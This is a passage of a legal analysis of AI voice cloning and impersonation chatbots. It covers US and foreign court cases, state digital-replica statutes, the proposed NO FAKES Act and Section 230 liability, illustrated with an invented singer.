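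Midler could point to the agency's call to her manager as proof that it wanted her in particular. Greene says Google never approached him, so he relies on the resemblance and on a forensic comparison. A company he hired, which searches the internet for deepfakes, reported 53–60% confidence, on a scale from -100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice in training. The company regards any score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters.

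That score is on the company's own scale, so it does not mean there is a 53–60% chance that Google used Greene's recordings. The comparison with other NPR presenters helps to rule out a general public-radio manner as the explanation, but many American men outside NPR must sound something like Greene, and Google's actor may be one of them. A high score could show that two voices are alike without showing why. Comparing the AI host with the actor would be the obvious further test.

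Listeners disagree about who the host sounds like. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote in 2024 that the voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other people named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. Under the instruction in *Waits*, Greene would need people who know his voice to have believed the host's voice was his, and the messages from his friends help him show that. It would weaken his case if the voice turned out to be a generic podcast voice that many people can match to a favourite host.

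In March Google (2026) moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Greene's claims because they were really about the copying of his recordings. In July Breyer sent it back to state court. He reasoned that each claim concerned the program's output, a voice like Greene's, and that any copying was only a means of producing it. Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had done the imitating. Breyer replied that *Midler* rested on the imitation of a voice, whoever or whatever performs it.

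The ruling helps people copied by chatbots, but Breyer was deciding only which court should hear the case, and federal judges resolve doubts on that question in favour of the state court. He did not consider whether Greene's claims were valid. He also noted that copyright would displace the unfair competition claim to the extent that Greene treated the copying itself as the wrong. Greene therefore has to present his case as one about imitation, although under *Midler* imitation alone does not violate section 3344.

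In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the allegations, even if true, would not break the law (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Greene can now try to prove his claims. The law firm Weintraub Tobin, in its podcast notes *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026), expects the case to depend on Google's training data and on whether Google knowingly used his voice. According to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), the two companies asked federal judges in August to dismiss lawsuits by audiobook narrators and others over the development of voice software.

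### OpenAI's Sky voice

The actor Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI never reached court, but it had better evidence of intent. In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. She had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. In May 2024 the company demonstrated ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, and Altman posted the word "her". Johansson said Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her, and OpenAI withdrew the voice, according to ABC News' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026).

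OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had hired before Altman approached Johansson. A company that casts someone who happens to sound like a star has not deliberately imitated the star. But Altman's request and his post would have given a jury some reason to think that OpenAI welcomed the resemblance and used it to promote the product. No court has decided whether that is enough under *Midler*.

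### Courts in Beijing, Berlin and Tokyo

Courts in other countries have been more willing to protect the voice itself. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice under the same rules as their portrait. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this rule in the case of a voice-over artist, surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company passed the recordings to a software firm, which turned them into a text-to-speech voice that became available to the public through a dubbing app.

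The court held that the law covers a synthetic voice if the public, or people who would know the speaker, can identify the person from its tone, intonation and way of speaking. It found that Yin could be identified this way. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to license an AI copy of her voice. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). It did not order the app's operator to pay damages, because it had bought what looked like a legitimate product and was not at fault. A chatbot platform that licenses its voices from a supplier might be able to use the same defence, at least until someone complains.

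The Berlin case is closer to a creator picking a voice from a library. Manfred Lehmann is the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber used a voice much like his to narrate two political videos that also promoted the YouTuber's online shop, and said it was a synthetic voice bought from an AI provider. In August 2025 the Berlin regional court held that this violated Lehmann's right to his own voice, which German law treats as part of the general right of personality. It made no difference whether a person or a computer produced the imitation, since many viewers would assume Lehmann had agreed to speak. The court awarded him €4,000, or €2,000 per video, as the licence fee he could have charged.

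In Japan, Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for playing Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok's operator over an anonymous account called "Nanami". Between July 2024 and September 2025, the account posted 188 videos about urban legends and the occult, narrated in a deep voice like his. It had more than 200,000 followers, and Tsuda's lawyers put its income at ¥500,000 to ¥750,000 a month, according to Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026). *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (V, 2026) reported that TikTok called the voice a "generic male voice" and relied on the uploader's statement that the AI was trained on a friend's voice.

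On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised for the first time in Japan that publicity rights can protect a voice. Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice a symbol of individual personality, like a portrait. The unauthorised use of a voice infringes the right when the user clearly intends to exploit its commercial appeal, a test that resembles the one Japan's Supreme Court set in 2012 for magazine photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* describes the decision as covering AI voices that merely resemble a celebrity's.

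Tsuda still lost because the account and its videos were already gone, so the court had nothing left to order TikTok to delete. Press reports of the ruling differ. ABC News quotes the judge as applying the word "infringement" to the use of Tsuda's own commercial appeal, but Tech Times UK reports that she did not decide whether these particular videos infringed his rights. Either way, the court did not settle whether the voice came from Tsuda or from the uploader's friend. The account's name may have been Tsuda's best evidence of intent, since someone who wanted a generic male narrator had no reason to name the account after Tsuda's character.

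### What a person copied by a bot would have to prove

Suppose Dana Reyes, the invented Los Angeles singer, finds a bot that sounds like her on a subscription platform. If it uses her name or photograph, she has evidence that the creator meant to copy her and may not need a separate voice claim. Her voice matters most when the creator has left out her name. Either way, she must also show that the use was commercial, which is hard against an unpaid fan. *Midler* and *Waits* both concerned advertisements. A voice inside a paid service is a less familiar commercial use, although Greene's case is testing it.

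If the creator picked a stock voice, Reyes's main difficulty is proving intent, because the voice may belong to an actor who has never heard of her. She would have to show that her own voice is distinctive and widely known, that people who know it took the bot's voice for hers, and that the creator chose it for that reason. The platform's records could help, for instance by showing that the creator had searched the voice library for her name. Clues in the bot's description could also identify her, as in *White v. Samsung*, even if the voice alone would not. A claim against the platform would be harder unless its staff had named or promoted the voice with her in mind. She might need to prove less in Germany, where Lehmann won against someone who said he had simply bought a synthetic voice.

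Reyes has a much simpler case against a creator who cloned a recording. If the platform has kept the uploaded clip, it proves both where the voice came from and that the creator intended to copy it. She can argue that the bot uses her own voice, not an imitator's, and so falls under section 3344, though the defendant will reply that software generated every sound. Under New York law, *Lehrman* supports a claim even for someone who is not famous. Yin's case suggests that a performer in China could also win if listeners who know her can recognise her, whoever owns the recording. Reyes's record label may have a copyright claim over the uploaded clip, but the bot's new speech would not infringe copyright in the recording. If Reyes's own claim rested only on the copying, it would risk preemption.

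When a creator generates a voice from a typed description, the wording matters. "A warm, husky Louisiana alto in her forties" describes thousands of women, and *Midler* protects a particular person's voice, not an accent or a style of singing. If the creator typed "like Dana Reyes", the request would show intent. A harder case is a creator who never names Reyes but rejects forty voices and keeps the one that fans mistake for hers. Reyes would then need the creator's earlier attempts as well as the finished voice, and a software comparison could at most support what listeners say. Some newer statutes protect a voice whether or not it is famous. Without such a statute, a teacher whose former partner imitated her voice from a written description would probably have no voice claim in California, because few people know how she sounds.

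## What do the new digital-replica laws add, and do they reach chatbots?

The teacher who would probably have no voice claim in California would have a stronger case in Tennessee, at least if her former partner put the bot online for others to use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects everyone's voice, famous or not. It covers any sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular person, whether "the actual voice or a simulation" (statute quoted in Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*). The former partner could not defend himself by showing that he had copied no recording.

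California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on digital replicas, Denmark's government has proposed one, and the US Senate is considering a federal bill. Several drop requirements that defeat ordinary people's claims under older law, such as fame and a commercial purpose. But they protect voices and pictures, and an impersonation bot may use only text.

### The state laws and Denmark's proposal

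| Law | Who it protects | What it restricts | Who is liable | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone, including for at least ten years after death | Publishing a voice or likeness without permission; offering tools made mainly to copy a particular person | Anyone who knows there was no permission | Court order, losses and profits; also a misdemeanour | In force since 1 July 2024 |
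| California, AB 2602 | People who contract to perform or provide other services | Vague clauses that let a replica replace their work, if they had no lawyer or union | The other party to the contract | The clause is unenforceable | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| California, AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | Using a replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without the heirs' consent | Whoever makes or distributes the replica | $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2025 |
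| New York, General Obligations Law section 5-302 | People who contract to perform or provide other services | Much the same clauses as AB 2602 | The other party to the contract | The clause is unenforceable | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| New York, Civil Rights Law section 50-f | Performers who lived in New York when they died, for 40 years | Using a replica in certain audiovisual works and musical performances without the heirs' consent | Whoever uses the replica | $2,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater, plus profits | In force since 2021; amended December 2025 |
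| Illinois, HB 4875 | Everyone, including for 50 years after death | Knowingly publishing a recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorised replica | The publisher, and anyone who knowingly helps | $1,000 or losses and profits, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Denmark, proposed change to the Copyright Act | Everyone, including for 50 years after death | Publicly sharing a realistic digital imitation of someone's looks or voice without consent | Whoever shares it | Removal and compensation | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |

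The two contract laws, and a similar one in Illinois, matter for licensed bots because they govern deals that a performer has signed. They would not help against an impersonation bot, because the person it copies has not signed a deal. AB 1836 and section 50-f apply only to people who have died.

The ELVIS Act goes furthest of the laws in force. Tennessee enacted it on 21 March 2024, according to the AI-law database AGORA's entry *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024). Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices* lists three grounds for a lawsuit. The first resembles older publicity law and covers the knowing use of a name, photograph, voice or likeness for advertising, fundraising and similar purposes. The second applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing the person did not authorise it. It doesn't require the defendant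 to have sold or advertised anything, so it could reach a fan who runs a free bot with a cloned voice. But it does not mention names, so it would not reach a bot that only writes under someone's name.

The third ground covers anyone who offers software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness. EP, a payroll company for film and television productions, says it takes direct aim at AI platforms. A platform with millions of bots would reply that its main purpose is not to copy any particular person, and the makers of a general voice-cloning model could say the same. The ground better fits a smaller target, such as a voice in a public library that the uploader has labelled with a singer's name. Whether the third ground matters for chatbots depends on whether a single bot counts as a "service", which is an open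 question.

Dickinson Wright reads the Tennessee definition of "voice" as broad enough to cover human imitators, including cover bands. Illinois's law covers only computer-made replicas "fixed" in a sound recording or audiovisual work, so it is hard to apply to a live conversation.

Two other laws only partly address the problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, but a bot that complies can still copy someone without permission. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported material, but it applies only to intimate images. The bill had the same limit when the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* described it in 2024.

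### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

The federal bill, the NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591), is not yet law. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced it on 20 May with 14 co-sponsors, evenly divided between the parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reported, and it went to the full Senate with amendments. Two earlier versions had failed, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) suggested that this one might have the best chance so far. Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported that in late November Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it. If the bill has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce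 it again.

The provisions below come from the committee's amended version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or "transmission" in which the person did not perform, or in which someone has materially altered the person's performance. Sampling and remixing do not count if the copyright owner has authorised them.

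This definition would remove several obstacles that Bette Midler and Tom Waits faced. The person copied need not be famous, and the maker need not have used a recording or sold anything. A sound-alike generated from a typed description can be a digital replica if people readily identify it as a particular person. But the definition is narrower than Midler's rule in that it covers only computer-generated imitations, so it would exclude the singers who imitated Midler and Waits.

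The committee added a limit under which a defendant is not liable for publishing a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer is not evidence of coincidence. The limit does not apply when the person is recognised and their voice or likeness has commercial value, so a famous person might win even if nobody had tried to copy them. In David Greene's dispute with Google, Greene loses under *Midler* if Google did not set out to imitate him, but under the bill he could argue that he is too well known for the limit to apply. He would still have to show that the voice was readily identifiable as his and that Google knew it was an unauthorised replica.

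Each person would own the right to authorise replicas of themselves. They could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would need a court's approval and would end on their eighteenth birthday. These limits would not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas.

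After a licence ends, the holder could keep using replicas made under it in the ways the licence allowed. This works well for a finished film, but a licensed chatbot keeps producing new speech, and the bill does not specify whether speech generated after the licence expires counts as continued use of the old replica or as a new replica.

The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, if they showed authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. The committee made renewal easier for performers' estates by counting a recording still on sale as such use.

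The new right would help Megan Garcia more than Florida's publicity statute does. Her son Sewell Setzer died in 2024, so the ten years have not run out, and the right would pass to his heirs, who could include his parents. It would apply to people who died before the law passed, but only to conduct after that date, so she could not sue over the bots her lawyers found in 2025. Jennifer Crecente died in 2006, so her family would need to register her right within 90 days of the law taking effect and show authorised public use of her voice or likeness in the two years before it passed. Her father would also face the problem that the bot displayed her real yearbook photo, which is not computer-generated.

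### Who could be sued

The bill would prohibit two things. The first is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The committee's text does not forbid production alone, although Donaldson's summary describes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" replicas. Someone who cloned an ex-partner's voice and talked to it at home would not violate this part, and the ex-partner would have no more protection than under existing law.

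The bill would also make companies liable for offering a product or service that copies specifically identified people without permission. The claimant would have to show that the product was primarily designed for this purpose, that it had little other commercial use, or that the seller promoted it for this purpose. A company that sells a general voice-cloning program would not be liable merely because a customer used it to copy a singer, but a company that advertised an unauthorised "talk to Dana Reyes" voice app would be.

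Liability also requires that the creator knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Reyes's fan never asked her, so he or she could hardly deny knowing. A creator who honestly believed they had permission would avoid liability by taking the bot down as soon as they learned otherwise.

A platform's liability depends on the type of service. Sites that mostly give the public access to user-uploaded material are liable only if they have received a formal notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Other online services can get similar treatment by registering an agent with the US Copyright Office, but only for material that a third party placed on the service. All other companies are liable if they have actual knowledge, even without a formal notice.

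Chatbot platforms are hard to classify. Users upload the pictures, voice clips and descriptions, which suggests the first category. But people visit mainly for replies that the platform's model writes, so a court could find that the platform mostly provides generated material. The platform could then register as another kind of service and argue that a creator "directed" each reply. Reyes would answer that the creator supplied a voice clip but the platform produced every sentence spoken in that voice.

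The bill protects other registered services only for third-party material, but sets no such limit for sites that mostly host uploads. If Facebook is such a site, a literal reading would let Meta demand a formal notice before being liable for a Taylor Swift replica that its own employee had made. Congress probably did not intend this, and a court might reject that reading.

### Takedown and stay-down

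A person who found an unauthorised replica would send the platform's agent a signed notice identifying the person copied and the location of the material. The notice would have to state a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions applied. Anyone writing on the person's behalf would have to swear that they were authorised to do so.

The platform would avoid liability by removing the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", with no fixed deadline. It would have to notify both the complainant and the person who posted the material. Services other than search engines and sites made up mostly of user uploads would also need a policy of closing repeat offenders' accounts.

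Sites that mostly host uploads would also have a stay-down duty to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported material. The bill defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific to one piece of material that a false match is effectively impossible, such as a hash (a short code calculated from a file).

That works for a video that people repost, but poorly for a bot. Suppose Reyes reports a bot with her cloned voice and the platform deletes it. The next day another fan uploads a different ten-second clip of her and types a new description. The new clip does not match the old one's fingerprint, and the new bot's speech will not match either, because the bot generates new sentences. The platform would have no duty to look for the new bot, since the bill otherwise requires no monitoring. Reyes would have to find it and send another notice.

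The creator could send a counter-notice if they thought the platform had removed the bot by mistake. They would have to sign it in front of a notary, give their address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and explain under penalty of perjury why the material was lawful. The platform would pass the counter-notice to the complainant. If the complainant did not sue, the platform could restore the material after at least 14 days, but would not have to.

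A complainant could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena forcing the platform to identify an anonymous creator. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the complaint had merit.

### Damages

A successful claimant would receive their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work for an individual, and $25,000 per work for a company that is not an online service or for an online service that has made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. An online service that has made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. The same amounts would apply to each forbidden product or service, except that an online service that has made no good-faith effort would owe the full $750,000 for each one.

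Courts could also order a defendant to stop, and award punitive damages for wilful conduct. A winning claimant would recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the claimant had sued in bad faith. Reyes would therefore risk less money than under California's section 3344, where the loser pays the winner's legal fees.

These sums are hard to apply to a chatbot because the bill does not define a "work". If Reyes's bot has spoken 1,000 replies, a platform that tried to comply would owe $25,000 if the whole bot is one work, or $25 million if each reply is a work. Judges would probably resist the larger figure, as the California court did under a different statute in *Miller v. Collectors Universe*. The part of the bill about products avoids this problem because a bot is more naturally counted as one service.

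### Exclusions, state law and Section 230

The bill excludes replicas in news, public affairs and sports coverage if the replicas are relevant to the subject. It also excludes documentaries and historical or biographical works, even somewhat fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses are also excluded, as are advertisements for any of these works. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Libraries, archives and non-profit educational institutions have separate protections.

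A fan's companion bot does not fit comfortably into any of these exceptions. A museum's talking bot of a politician who died in 1990 could qualify as biographical, but might lose that protection if it insisted it was the real person. A satirical bot could qualify as parody because of what it does, not because its page is labelled as parody. The bill expressly rules out a defence based on a disclaimer that the replica was unauthorised or made with AI. How far the Constitution would protect such bots is a separate question.

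The revised NO FAKES Act would override state claims that protect a person's voice or visual likeness against digital replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025. The California and Illinois laws took effect the day before, so they and Tennessee's would survive. States could also continue to pass laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. New York's December 2025 amendment could be vulnerable to the extent that it created new claims. Sen. Blackburn's office described the bill more broadly in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, as overriding future state laws on digital replicas.

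The bill would also count, by its own terms, as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use Section 230 immunity against claims under the bill. They might still have that immunity against other claims over the same bot.

### Testing the definitions on four bots

Suppose fans make four bots of Dana Reyes on the same platform, each free to use and none with her permission.

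The first bot uses only text. It has Reyes's full name, home town, divorce, tour stories and way of joking, and it claims to be her. It is not a digital replica under the federal bill, because text, however convincing, does not represent her voice or visual likeness. "Voice" here means sound, not writing style. Illinois's law and Denmark's proposal have the same gap. Tennessee's first ground covers names, but a free bot that advertises nothing would probably fall outside it. Reyes would have to rely on older claims, such as the right of publicity or defamation, and a platform could lawfully ignore a takedown notice sent under the bill.

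A creator who received a notice about a talking bot could easily exploit this gap by deleting the voice and picture and leaving the rest of the persona running. The sexual messages that Meta's Muse wrote while playing real people would also fall outside the definition if they were only text.

**Text with a realistic portrait.** If the second creator uses an image generator to make a photorealistic portrait of Reyes, that portrait is a digital replica. A genuine press photo is not, because it is not newly generated and Reyes did appear in it. A cartoon would fail the "highly realistic" test. The bill would therefore treat the AI portrait more harshly than the real photo, even though visitors might find the real one more persuasive. The photographer could make a copyright complaint about the press photo, but Reyes usually could not. Even when the portrait is a replica, only the picture counts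 as one, so the platform could comply with a notice by deleting it while the bot continued to answer as Reyes.

**Text with a cloned voice.** The third bot plays a spoken greeting on its page and reads its replies aloud. The greeting is the clearest case of the four because it is a stored recording, in a voice listeners recognise, that every visitor can play. The federal bill would cover it, and the Tennessee and Illinois laws already apply to such recordings if the creator knew that Reyes had not agreed.

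It is less certain that these laws cover the spoken replies. Each reply is a new audio file made for one listener, and the federal bill and the Illinois law require the replica to be available to the public. The platform would argue that nobody else can hear that file. Reyes would reply that anyone can open the bot and hear her voice. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument about copyright in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), when it held that a company performed television programmes publicly even though it sent each subscriber a separate stream. But Aereo's subscribers watched the same programmes, while each visitor to the bot hears something different.

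The fourth bot talks in live phone calls and uses no stored audio. Illinois law probably doesn't cover it unless the platform saves the call, because otherwise no recording "fixes" the voice. The federal definition does not use the word "fixed", and it lists transmissions as well as recordings. A call from the platform's computers to a visitor's phone is a transmission in the ordinary sense, and the word "transmission" would add little if it covered only recordings. The best reading is that a live call can contain a digital replica.

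Other parts of the bill are hard to apply to live speech. They refer to removing, fingerprinting and counting damages for the "work embodying" a replica, which suggests a file that somebody can find and delete. A platform could cite them to argue that "transmission" means streaming finished material. This is less of a problem under the Tennessee law, which defines a voice as a sound "in a medium" and covers anyone who transmits it to the public.

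Reyes's best federal claim over the third and fourth bots would probably treat the bot itself as the forbidden service. It is available to the public, it has her name on it, and its voice is meant to sound like her. She would not have to prove that any particular call was public or recorded. The platform would argue that the only service is the whole site, which has many other uses. The creator would find that harder to argue, because they built one bot of one person.

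### Would platforms remove too much?

The main objection to the NO FAKES Act is that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas (Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*). NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed an earlier version on free-speech grounds. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), some senators who let the bill through committee also had doubts. Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Alex Padilla was concerned about the duties it would place on platforms.

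The amounts in the bill support the objection. Suppose a satirical bot with a politician's cloned voice earns a platform $100 a year, and the politician sends a notice. Deleting the bot loses the platform $100. If the platform keeps the bot and a court later decides that it was not satire, the platform owes at least $25,000 plus the politician's legal fees. Deleting the bot would be cheaper even if the chance of losing in court were only one in 200.

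The bill reduces a platform's liability for only one kind of honest mistake. A platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. A cloned voice obviously is one, so a platform that reasonably believed the bot was a parody gets no such relief, even though parody is the question on which it most needs room for error.

Supporters of the bill reply that it now protects people who post lawful material. Sen. Blackburn's office presented the counter-notice procedure as a free-speech safeguard that earlier versions lacked. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would also owe $25,000, or actual damages and legal costs if those are greater. The bill treats a notice as knowingly false if the sender did not consider the exclusions in good faith, so lawyers who sent thousands of automatic complaints for celebrities would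 run a serious risk of penalties.

Performers also point out that delay harms the person copied. More than 16,000 people signed a letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The RIAA made the record industry's case for it in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Record companies have their own interest in the bill, which would let them sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract to them. Still, a free notice that a platform had a strong reason to obey would most help an unknown person with no lawyer.

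The safeguards protect bot creators less than they appear to. To file a counter-notice, an anonymous satirist would have to visit a notary and send their home address to the person they had mocked. The penalty for false statements also applies to counter-notices, so a creator who could owe $5,000 for the bot might risk $25,000 by defending it carelessly. Even after a perfect counter-notice, the bot would stay offline for at least two weeks, which could cover the end of an election campaign, and the platform could still decline to restore it.

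Congress could reduce the problem while keeping quick removal by requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, letting creators stay anonymous until the complainant sues, and extending the reasonable-belief rule to parody and the other exclusions. These changes would do little to hinder Reyes's complaint about an ordinary fan bot, because few fans would go to a notary to defend it.

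Platforms may also remove chatbots that the bill does not cover. If a moderator received a notice about Reyes's text-only bot, deleting it would take less time than checking that it contained no replica. Reyes would welcome the removal, but a politician could get a written satire removed the same way.

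## Who answers for the bot, its creator or the platform?

A fan who makes an unauthorised bot of Dana Reyes, the invented Los Angeles singer, has chosen to copy her and knows she has not agreed. But few fans could pay her much in damages, so her lawyers would also want to sue the platform. In the United States, the platform would probably rely first on Section 230, which generally protects platforms from liability for content that others supply. A court in Beijing has held a company liable for bots its users made of a celebrity, and the Delhi High Court has ordered platforms to remove such bots before hearing the platforms' side.

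### Who wrote the reply?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A platform that helps create a post can therefore lose its protection even if a user started the post. Courts usually ask whether the platform contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

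An older case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), favours platforms. Someone had filled in a dating site's questionnaire to set up a profile of the actress Christianne Carafano without her knowledge. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site because the user had supplied the answers, even though the site's questions had shaped the profile. A chatbot platform also gives users a form to fill in, but its model then writes sentences that the bot's creator never typed.

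In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. Investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock had sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites advertisements with generative AI. The ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces at length, describes a Reuters journalist's test of the tool. Asked for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", it added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg reasoned that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" but that the language was still Meta's creation. Similarly, when a chatbot's creator types a singer's name and two sentences about her, the platform's model writes what the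 bot says.

On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent advertisements. He reasoned that the core wrong was the choice to use the plaintiffs' likenesses in false endorsements, and that only the scammers had made that choice. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes this reasoning in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

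The *Suddeth* reasoning could hurt Reyes. Her bot is unlawful under publicity law because it uses her identity without permission, and the platform would say that the fan alone decided to use it. On that view, the model's sentences add content but don't contribute to the illegality. Reyes would reply that naming her in a form takes a few seconds, whereas the platform's model answers as her in every conversation, which is the main use of her identity. Her argument has some support from a 2024 case brought by Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire whose face appeared in fake cryptocurrency advertisements on Facebook. Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest’s U.S. Lawsuit* (2024) reported that Judge Casey Pitts let him try to prove that Meta itself, and not just the fraudsters, had misappropriated his name and likeness. Forrest alleged that Meta earned more from advertisements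 that included him.

Defamation is simpler because the wrong is the false statement itself, which the model generates. For example, the bot might falsely "confess" to a crime while posing as Reyes.

The argument for protecting platforms is that a generative tool is as neutral as a search box. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, point out that its output depends on what the user enters and that it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They also object to Seeborg calling Meta the creator of the text when he could have stopped at finding that Meta contributed to it. This distinction matters because someone who helps another person break the law is normally liable only if they knew about it, but under some laws the person who makes an unlawful statement is liable even without knowledge. The neutrality argument is weaker for character chat than for an advertising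 tool, because an advertiser can reject a draft before anyone else sees it, whereas a bot's creator never sees most of what the bot tells visitors.

No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. Even Reason, a libertarian magazine that regards the law as vital to online speech, has argued that a chatbot such as ChatGPT is itself the speaker. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell, describes the issue as unresolved. It notes that a California federal court let X keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, so platforms should be able to screen bots without losing Section 230 protection. Character.AI relied on free speech, not Section 230, when it asked a court to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

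*Bouck* is a limited precedent, because Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true and he dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to buyers of shares, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. That obstacle would not affect Reyes, whose complaint does not involve shares.

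In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. A platform that loses its Section 230 argument early may therefore have to litigate the whole case before it can appeal, so even a platform that eventually wins may have to spend more on its defence. Mike Masnick criticised the ruling on Techdirt's *section 230* page because he sees the quick dismissal of weak cases as the law's main benefit.

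Germany has no Section 230, and a Munich court has treated AI-generated text as Google's own. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, the court held Google directly responsible for the claims and temporarily barred it from repeating them.

### Is the right of publicity "intellectual property"?

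Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity law. If it does, a platform cannot use Section 230 as a defence to a publicity claim, whoever wrote the bot's replies.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had copied its images. Its claims included the models' publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit read Section 230's exception for "intellectual property" to cover only federal intellectual property law, such as copyright and trademark. State laws vary widely, and the court thought that exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting the growth of the internet. Section 230 can therefore block state publicity claims in California and the other western states in the circuit.

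The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided the opposite in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television news anchor, found that a picture of her from a shop's security camera was circulating online, including in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. She sued under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. A trial judge dismissed the case because of Section 230, but the Third Circuit let her claim against Facebook proceed.

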